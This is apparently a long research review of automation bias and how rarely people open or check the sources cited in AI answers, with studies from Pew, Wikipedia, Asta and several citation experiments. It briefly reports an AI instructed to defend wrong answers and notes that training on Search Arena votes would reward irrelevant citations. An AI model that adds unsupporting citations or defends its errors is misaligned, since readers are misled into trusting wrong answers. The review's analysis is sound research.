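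Low motivation can't fully explain these errors, because professionals make them too. The pilots and pathologists were working on problems from their own jobs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another study, in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose and the work felt easier even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

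It is harder to say whether professionals are less prone to the effect than crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data or make decisions. Even among studies in which an expert accepted or rejected a single AI suggestion, some found automation bias and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to studies that describe their tasks poorly, leave out realistic context or test people who would never use the system.

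Expertise seems to have mixed effects. In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But Mosier's pilots had plenty of experience, and it may have helped them imagine the missing indicators. Studies of experts also lack real stakes. The pilots knew that their engine was simulated, and the pathologists knew that no patient was waiting for the result, so both groups might be more careful at work. They might also be less careful there, because experiments are too short for anyone to get used to a system that has been right for months.

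### From gauges to prose

Gauges are about the easiest evidence to check. The students knew that the gauges were always right and could see at a glance whether a needle was in the red. Mosier argues that people can often judge physical cues such as size or colour intuitively, but have to work through numbers and text step by step. A cited article is text, is usually behind a link, and may be wrong. If people neglect a gauge on the same screen, bringing a source closer to the claim won't by itself make them read it.

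The error rates don't transfer easily to people reading a chatbot's answers. A student steering with a joystick had ten seconds to notice a gauge, whereas a reader can stop for as long as she likes. She may also know the subject or have a reason to care about the answer. The experiments are better evidence that people can ignore correct information in plain sight than of how often readers do so.

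A disagreement is also harder to see in prose. In the simulator, a gauge plainly contradicted the aid's recommendation, and Skitka's scenarios suggest that people handle such open conflicts fairly sensibly. But a citation looks like support for the claim, and the reader sees a conflict only if she opens the source and reads closely enough.

Mosier discusses the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered "−33", which in the active mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. The display showed the number the pilots expected, so a quick look would have reassured them. The matching £8,000 in the altered quotation from Sharon Graham could reassure a reader in the same way.

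The findings on omission errors apply least well to AI citations. The students' gauges showed every event, even those the aid failed to announce, so a student who watched them could catch the omissions. Citations accompany only the claims that an answer makes. If a chatbot lists a medicine's side effects but leaves out a dangerous one, a reader can check every citation and still not learn about it.

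## How often people open sources in everyday use

People rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer when nobody has asked them to check. In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers record their web browsing, which included 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, people opened a cited source on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They opened an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

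A reader might also use an ordinary result to check the summary above it. Counting both ordinary results and the summary's own links, people opened a source on only 9% of visits when there was a summary. The summary seems to replace reading the sources more often than it leads people to read them.

### How far to trust the 1%

Pew Research Center inferred clicks from the addresses of the pages people visited. It counted a click when the next page matched one of the first three links in the AI summary, so it missed clicks on any later link. It identified those links by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which could overstate how often people opened its sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyse the same data in *Investigating Click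 Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and note that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

The figure is also based on only an estimated 170 clicks in about 17,000 visits. This estimate assumes that people returned to the pages for the 12,593 searches with summaries as often as they returned to other search pages. Including the missed clicks might double the rate, but opening a source would be common only if there were many times more missed clicks than recorded ones.

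Google called the method unrepresentative and said that it still sends billions of clicks a day to websites, according to Particle's *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. The participants came from a panel that recruits people by home address to resemble the population, although people who agree to have their browsing tracked may be unusual in other ways. People make so many searches that billions of clicks could still mean a very low click rate. Google often argues that people follow the links inside its summaries, as TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* notes, but settling that would require a click rate rather than a total.

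How often people open sources affects publishers' income, and it is also relevant to a legal dispute over false claims in Google's summaries. Google has argued that people can check the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. People can check them, but Pew's figures suggest that they seldom do.

It is harder to say how much the summaries themselves reduce clicking. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when a film came out may need only the date. After Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about half as high when a summary appeared. Differences between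 people were larger. Someone one standard deviation above average in readiness to click had about five times the average person's odds.

In a field experiment that followed 1,000 users for two weeks, Agarwal and Sen found evidence that AI Overviews cause a substantial drop in clicks to other websites, as *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a 38% drop in clicks on ordinary results, with no gain in users' satisfaction.

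People now seem to leave Google even less often. In the first four months of 2026, 68% of American searches ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026). Those figures combine searches with and without an AI summary, so we can't tell from them whether people open cited sources more or less often than they did in March 2025.

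### Footnotes on Wikipedia

Readers rarely opened citations even before AI began writing them. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in the spring of 2019 (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). Readers opened a reference on 0.29% of page views, or about one in 300. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. Over the four weeks, 93% of the cited web addresses received no clicks.

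Resting the pointer on a footnote number opens a small box with details such as the source's title and publisher. Computer users kept this box open for more than a second on 1.4% of page views, so they looked at a source's description more often than they opened the source. Few people started to follow a citation, but when someone clicked on a footnote number, their next step was to open a source 34% of the time.

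People seem to open the sources of AI summaries more often than those of Wikipedia articles. The comparison is rough, because the typical AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long and appeared with its links on a search page, where people expect to click on something. A Wikipedia article can run to thousands of words and answer the reader's question without the need to open a source.

Most clicks on Wikipedia references don't look like checks either. Piccardi and colleagues compared articles similar in topic and popularity, and found that readers opened references on 0.68% of views of short articles and 0.27% of views of long ones. When an article grew substantially, its click rate fell. They conclude that people turn to references mainly when the article lacks what they want. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular, which suggests curiosity, although short,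 poor articles might also make readers more doubtful.

A low click rate does less harm on Wikipedia than in a private chat, because a reader who finds an error can correct it for everyone. Even at a low rate, Wikipedia's references received more than 14 million clicks in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025). The click logs also exclude Wikipedia's own editors, whose work includes checking sources.

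### Researchers and students

People whose work depends on sources open them more often, though still not in most cases. The Allen Institute for AI runs Asta, which includes one tool that finds academic papers and another that writes cited reports about them. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed more than 200,000 queries from February to August 2025. Users of the report-writing tool followed a link to a cited paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Users of the paper-finding tool followed a link to a paper at least 15% of the time.

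Weaker Asta reports attracted fewer clicks, whereas low-quality Wikipedia articles attracted more. If people clicked mainly to check doubtful claims, the weaker reports should have attracted more clicks too. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign of success, because people who clicked were more likely to come back. In both cases people were probably looking for something to read, so they clicked more when a Wikipedia article didn't provide it and when an Asta report pointed them to it.

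Asta's citations also open a card with an excerpt from the paper, so a user can check a claim without following the link. The rate at which people opened these cards rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10% would rise to only 12.7%. It is still notable, because familiarity with a system could lead people to check less. Haddad and colleagues think that users gradually learn that they can verify claims this way. In the paper-finding tool, clicks on links fell by 24% over the same number of queries, apparently because the list told users enough about each paper.

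Ouyang and Narechania observed 12 undergraduates who were asked to judge whether AI assistants' answers were accurate, which gave them more reason to look at references than people have in everyday use. Even so, they hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with each of the nine assistants. They did so most with ChatGPT, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

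Some of the students may have had good reason to agree. One question was why leaves change colour in autumn, which many could judge from what they already knew. Another asked whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change, which no single reference could settle. The researchers also recorded only mouse activity, so they would have missed a student who recognised a source's name on the screen. With only 12 people in an experiment, the exact rates mean little, but asking people to judge accuracy evidently doesn't ensure that they open the evidence.

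| Setting | What counts as opening a source | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google pages with an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Opening one of the first three cited links | 1% of visits |
| English Wikipedia (Piccardi and colleagues) | Opening at least one linked reference | 0.29% of page views |
| Asta's cited reports (Haddad and colleagues) | Following a link to at least one cited paper | About 4–6% of reports |
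| Students judging ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |

### Clinicians

It would be more useful to know how often clinicians open the evidence behind an AI's account of a patient, because a mistake could harm someone else. Hospitals could measure this, but published rates seem scarce.

Scout, a tool in Duke University's health system, answers questions about a patient's record. Every claim has a citation that opens a card with the note or test result behind the claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The measures it lists include how many people used Scout, how often they returned, what they asked and what it cost, but not how often they opened the cards.

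Scout's users may have little reason to suspect an error. In an earlier trial, a manual review of 187 of its claims found no fabrications, and clinicians finished their tasks 37.6% faster with it. If those claims were a random sample, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Even if only one claim in a thousand were fabricated, 80,465 answers with one claim each would contain about 80 fabrications, and most summaries of a patient's record make many claims. Whether anyone would notice the fabrications depends on how often users open the sources, which nobody has reported.

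Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, gave 46 clinicians summaries of invented patients. Clicking on any sentence opened the original note at the matching line, and the clinicians could check as much or as little as they wanted. They rated the design highly, and one praised being able to "verify the statements that matter" without losing the thread. But the study collected ratings and comments, not clicks, so it doesn't show how often they checked. A clinician may value being able to check a sentence without doing it much. Another participant said that seeing the exact line made it "much easier to trust the summary", and that trust may have extended to sentences the participant never clicked.

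### What people say they do

Survey results differ greatly from the logs. In the summer of 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries on AI answers in search results. Among those who had seen one in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

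The report describes these answers as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but they are hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%. Even if the 33% clicked on only one AI answer in ten, which hardly counts as "often", and nobody else clicked at all, the overall click rate would be 3.3%, more than three times Pew's figure. This assumes that everyone saw the same number of AI answers.

Some of the gap may come from differences in what the researchers measured. The survey covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan and the UK as well as the US. It also gave each person equal weight, whereas a log gives more weight to people who search a lot. Some respondents may have been thinking of clicks on the ordinary results below the AI answer. Respondents may also have overreported how often they click, because a source they opened is easier to remember than the dozens of answers they only read, and because they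 may want to seem careful. The Reuters Institute itself warns of both problems.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mainly because only 9% of people used chatbots for news. Among those users, 42% said they always or often clicked through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

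*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from another survey, which Ipsos carried out in Britain for the AOP, a publishers' association. Only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, which may explain why more of them say they click.

Logs don't record why people click, so surveys are still the best source on their reasons. The Decoder reports that among chatbot users who click through to news, 51% said they did so for more detail, 44% to verify facts and 43% to find out about the source. People who click through from search engines and social media were more likely to want detail (59% and 60%) and less likely to want to verify something. A larger share of clicks from chatbots may therefore be real checks, even if chatbots prompt few clicks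 overall.

In the six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly out of suspicion, those who distrusted the answers should have clicked more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who trust the answers use the links to read further, or that people come to trust the answers after finding that the sources match. Another explanation may be that people who distrust AI answers skip them altogether and so have no need to check them.

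### Questioning the chatbot instead

Users question chatbots' answers far more often than they appear to open sources. In the 489,283 exchanges that Biswas and Lin examined, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers.

This figure isn't comparable with a click rate. The exchanges include only answers that users replied to, which excludes anyone who read an answer and left. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to have them collected. And asking "Are you sure?" isn't verification. A correction is better evidence of checking, because someone who writes that the official notice gives a different date may well have read the notice. But she could also be relying on memory, and the records don't include clicks that would show which she did.

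Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers invoked an authority but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller. When a person reviewed a small sample of the passages that software had flagged as invoking authority, only 67% did, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. Also, almost 40% of the Perplexity answers that used citation-like language had no link or source left in the record, although users probably saw one on the screen.

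Users were more likely to question an answer when the records preserved a web address in it. Compared with other answers, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 1.73 times as high, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.86 times as high. Visible links might make people more critical, but chatbots may also supply more links when the subject is contested or the user has already been difficult. Records like these can't distinguish between the two explanations.

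### What a click can reveal

A reader who doesn't open a source hasn't necessarily accepted the answer carelessly. She may already know that it is right, not care whether it is, or have seen enough in a preview or excerpt. She may also check somewhere else, like the respondent to the six-country survey who "went back and checked the responses from another source". In Pew's data, this would appear as another search or a move to a different site, and closing the browser to ask a colleague would appear as ending the session. A reader who ignores an answer because she finds it implausible may leave the same record as one who believes it.

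A reader can open a source without checking the claim. They may want more detail or want to buy something, or they may never find the relevant line on the page. A click shows only that the reader noticed the citation and opened the source, which are the first two steps toward acting on a mismatch between the source and the claim.

Click rates do, however, limit how many errors people can catch by opening the cited sources. Suppose one AI summary in ten is wrong and people open a cited source on 1% of visits. If they are no more likely to open one when the summary is wrong, they do so for 1% of the wrong summaries. If they open sources only when the summary is wrong, they still do so for only 10% of the wrong summaries. If one summary in a hundred were wrong, the same click rate could cover every error, but only if readers knew which summaries were wrong before opening a source.

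## Experiments on citations and trust

Readers who don't open a source can still see that it is there, and this may change how much they trust the answer. Researchers test this by showing people answers with and without citations. Some also deliberately use citations that don't support the answer, to find out whether people trust it more anyway.

### Answers to people's own questions

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues paid 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. The researchers found valid citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer. Some participants instead got random citations from other people's questions.

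Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and four more made no detectable difference. Participants may have thought that one source was enough, as Ding and colleagues suggest, or ratings above 8 may have left little room for an increase. The search for citations began only after ChatGPT had written the answers, so even the valid citations, though on the right topic, didn't necessarily support the answers' claims.

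Each citation appeared only as a number, and its web address popped up when a participant hovered over it. Ding and colleagues counted each hover as a check. Of the participants with citations, 42% checked at least once, but they checked only 9.8% of the cited answers. Few of these checks may have involved verifying the answer, since hovering showed only an address.

Hovering also depends on the display. In the group with five citations, 58% of participants checked at least once, compared with 25% of those with one. Five citations may make people more curious, but they also make it easier to hover over one by accident. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) tested four ways of displaying sources with 394 people. People hovered much more when the sources were more visible, but they rarely clicked on one in any of the four displays.

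The lower trust ratings for checked answers fit Baier's view of trust, but this is only a correlation because Ding and colleagues randomised the citations, not the checking. For example, people who check may be harsher raters. After someone checked a random citation, their trust in later answers did not fall significantly.

### The same answers with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. All of them read answers, taken from Google's AI summaries, to the same nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw them without. They rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score from 1 to 7.

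Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. Presenting the same text to a third group as an ordinary search result, rather than as AI writing, raised willingness to share by 0.141 points.

The main analysis makes these effects look more certain than they are, because it treats one person's nine ratings almost as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also shuffled the participants among the groups 500 times, and differences as large as the real ones appeared by chance in 3% of the shuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effects are probably real, but both percentages are close to the usual 5% cut-off.

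Links also made participants spend 5.9 seconds longer per page, on top of roughly 50 seconds, and click 0.33 more times per page. The click count includes every click on the page, even those used to enter ratings, so it doesn't show how many people opened a link. If all the extra clicks opened links, participants opened about one for every three pages. Most of the extra time and clicking came on the first few pages.

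Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in an answer spent less time on it, which they interpret as a possible sign of less critical reading. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time, so trust is a poor predictor of how carefully anyone read.

### Whether bad citations lower trust

The two experiments' results on bad citations appear to conflict. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one and found no significant difference in trust.

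| Comparison | Scale | Difference in trust | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid citations against none (Ding and colleagues) | 1–10 | +0.39 | 0.09 |
| Random citations against valid ones (Ding and colleagues) | 1–10 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| Links against no links (Li and Aral) | 1–7 | +0.09 | 0.02 |
| One bad link against all valid links (Li and Aral) | 1–7 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The gap of 0.27 points is hard to explain, because random and valid citations looked identical until participants hovered over them, which they did for only about one answer in ten. If bad citations affected only those answers, they would have had to lower trust in them by about 2.7 points to produce the overall gap. But when participants checked random citations, their trust in those answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Seeing one irrelevant address could also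 have made people distrust later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for that effect and didn't find it. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance.

Their analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as independent. In Li and Aral's experiment, the shuffling test implies about twice as much uncertainty as the main analysis. If the same were true here, the effect of valid citations would still be barely statistically significant, but the difference between random and valid citations would not be.

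In the published abstract, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. By their estimates, trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none (0.39 minus 0.27, with rounding), a difference that could easily be chance. The only direct comparison they report is between answers whose random citations participants had checked and answers without citations. The answers with checked citations scored slightly lower, and the difference wasn't significant.

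Li and Aral's test is also limited because its bad answers were only slightly bad. Each participant saw bad links in three of seven answers, and the other links in those answers worked. For five of the seven searches, the bad link was broken, so participants had to click it to notice. For the other two, it led to an irrelevant page, and the estimated effect on trust is so imprecise (−0.009, with a standard error of 0.066) that trust could have fallen enough to cancel the whole benefit of having links. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook an occasional broken link, but it didn't test how they would respond to an answer in which every link was bad.

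Li and Aral left two searches out of this comparison because Google's own answers to them already contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links still significantly raised trust in it. The answer about vaccines misreported the ages for which its source recommended a booster, and links had no significant effect on trust in that answer. These are only two answers, but in the first case links raised trust in a real answer that was partly wrong.

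People can trust good and bad links equally without being gullible. They can't judge the quality of a link they haven't opened, and if cited answers are right more often than uncited ones, it is sensible to trust cited answers somewhat more. But a developer could then win trust by adding links without making sure that they support the answer.

### Votes for answers with irrelevant citations

Irrelevant citations may also help an answer win when people compare two answers directly. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a public website where people asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and chose the one they preferred. The researchers used an AI model to compare claims with the pages they cited in about 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes (a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical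 model), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Longer answers also won more votes, for example. Some claims with "irrelevant" citations differed only subtly from the source. Still, if voters had been checking the citations, supporting ones should have had a clear advantage. Training a model on these votes would reward it almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

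Voters also preferred answers with more citations, whereas Ding and colleagues found no benefit from citations beyond the first. The voters saw two answers side by side, which makes a difference in the number of citations easy to notice. Ding and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time, always with the same number of citations.

### Source icons that nobody could open

Warren and colleagues tested source icons that participants could not open. In June 2025, each of the 5,151 participants looked at a phone screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability, and the rest had one of five: a confidence label, a confidence percentage, a speech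 bubble about confidence, source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording in the answer.

Icons alone produced the second-highest trust ratings, after confidence labels. They scored significantly higher than percentages, but not significantly higher than no indicator. The type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. These results fit poorly with the idea that any sign of a source makes people much more trusting, although people may care less about a screenshot of someone else's conversation than about an answer to their own question.

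Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answers were that a snake plant should be watered every day and that the maximum dose of labetalol is about three times its real value. A statement of high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with a statement of low confidence, about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers.

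The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. This time the indicators had no effect, and trust depended overwhelmingly on whether the answer had been right. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told whether an answer is correct, so the earlier ratings are a better guide to ordinary use.

### Evidence that lowers trust in weak answers

Evidence can also make people more discerning. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. The researchers had deliberately made one answer in each pair worse. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 when the same pairs came with added explanations.

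In two-thirds of the comparisons, the explanations were about sources. The better answer came with its source passages, and the worse one with a notice that it had no traceable origin or verifiable references. In the rest, workers saw a note on whether the answer had left out important aspects of the topic. Workers chose the better answer only 55% of the time, which is surprising given such plain warnings. Some said that sources didn't matter for subjective questions, and others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical. Only 21 people took part, and seeing the same pair twice may have made them think they should change their minds.

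The warnings in *Trust Me on This* were always true, and an AI system that cites irrelevant pages is unlikely to provide such warnings. But people can also respond to evidence without a warning. In experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot's claims about data cited the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. The cited evidence could expose an error directly, whereas a numbered link looks much the same whether or not the page supports the claim.

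### From ratings to decisions

Trust ratings can't show whether people would act differently, and the earlier invented example shows why this matters. In that example, 500 of 1,000 readers accept a wrong answer when it has no citation. When it has one, 82 readers catch the error. If more than about 54% of the other 918 accept the answer, the citation does harm, because more readers accept the wrong answer than would without it.

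Suppose that people accept an answer when their trust passes some threshold, and that trust follows a bell curve. The effect that Li and Aral found would then raise acceptance from 50% to about 53%, and about 490 of the 1,000 people would be wrong, compared with 500 without a citation. The effect that Ding and colleagues found for valid citations would raise acceptance to about 57%, and about 520 would be wrong. So the citation could help or harm slightly, depending on which estimate is closer to the truth. But if only 1% of readers open a source, as in Pew Research Center's Google data, about five of the 1,000 would catch the error. Even the smaller rise in trust would then leave about 530 people wrong, 30 more than without a citation.

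The threshold is the weak point in this calculation. Someone who already meant to accept an answer can rate it half a point higher without acting any differently. A small average rise could also hide a few people whose decision depended entirely on the link. Willingness to share is closer to behaviour but is still only a stated intention, and participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of the extra trust they measured was probably deserved.

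## Experiments on catching wrong answers

To test whether sources help people reject wrong answers, researchers must show people wrong answers with and without sources, then record the answers people give. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity.

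Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added a paragraph of explanation, one added three links, and one added both. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web. Participants never learned which answers were right.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
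|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 points when there was one. They didn't cut agreement with right answers, so people weren't simply becoming more sceptical. These figures show a change in people's decisions, which a trust rating doesn't measure. Because there were only two possible answers, everyone who disagreed with a wrong answer was right.

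People still accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the questions were hard. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. The wrong answer therefore often sounded more plausible than the right one, which is probably why people who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. People who know more about a subject would reject more wrong answers on their own, so the links would prevent fewer mistakes.

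The links were also better than many that people see in practice. All led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding a contradiction. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

### How much of the gain came from clicking

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Participants opened links about as often when Theta was wrong (25% of the time) as when it was right (27%), so they weren't directing their checks at the errors.

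When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, and people who saw links but didn't open any gave it 24.2% of the time. Without links, the figure was 19.5%. Links therefore raised the overall rate by about 8 points, to 27.4%, and we can split that gain between the quarter of cases with a click and the rest:

- With a click: 0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) = 4.4 points
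- Without a click: 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5) = 3.5 points

At face value, more than two-fifths of the gain came from cases in which nobody opened a source. The visible web addresses may have made people think harder, or opening a link on one question may have taught them to doubt Theta on the next. The difference of 4.7 points could also be due to chance, since it falls just short of statistical significance even if we treat every answer as independent.

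The split also assumes that the people who clicked would otherwise have been right 19.5% of the time, like everyone else. But they chose to click, so they may have been more careful or better informed. Suppose they would have been right 30% of the time without links. The others would then have been right 16% of the time, and clicking would account for only 1.8 of the 8 points. If people clicked mainly when they were stumped, and would otherwise have been right 10% of the time, clicking would account for 6.8 points. Kim and colleagues randomised the links but not the clicks, so their experiment can't show how many of the 8 points came from clicking.

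When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They had completed the first two steps of checking, so they must have failed at a later one. The researchers picked the three links at random from Perplexity's list, and some pages may not have contained the answer. A reader who opened a page about Brazil's population would still have had to find the continent's figure and compare the two. People spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

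People checked sources much more often when a researcher was watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud on a video call, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment. One question was how many grains of rice would land on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until checking the sources. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and kept the wrong one four times.

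*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) has the same self-selection problem. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short news videos, which everyone could watch. Some people also had an AI assistant that answered correctly for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. In that round, people with the assistant who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it did only 5 to 9 points worse than people without the assistant. But many of those who watched never asked the AI anything, so they didn't have to catch its errors.

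A better measure of checking is how often people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video. They did so for 7.9% of questions about the shortest videos when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. For longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some people evidently became suspicious, but most did not, and average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5. People without an AI watched the relevant part for 75% of questions, so most were willing to look at the evidence when they had no easier way to get an answer.

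### Explanations and overreliance

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were paragraphs of supporting detail like those chatbots usually write. They raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 9 points and with its wrong answers by 7, averaged over responses with and without links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation supporting the false claim about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half rather than two-thirds. People could notice these contradictions without opening anything, but they still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

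*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with sources by having 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, a fourth both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth arguments for both sides. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of claims.

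| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. Showing the passages along with the explanation didn't reliably fix this, even though people given both took as long as those given only passages, and so presumably read them. Each group had just 16 people, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

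*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model than the ChatGPT of 2023, which was far weaker than current models. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People with the full article took 46 seconds per fact and accepted 71.5% of the facts, people with three relevant passages took 33 seconds and accepted 64.7%, and people with an AI's explanation took 25 seconds and accepted 86.5%. Together with the groups' overall accuracy, these figures imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the passages and 40% with the explanation.

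The researchers assigned checking as a task in this experiment and excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the evidence, so the low figure for explanations doesn't come from people skipping them. But the explanations were also misleading, because participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It only sometimes objected when the answer was wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about how people respond to an AI defending an error than about how they respond to an honest second opinion.

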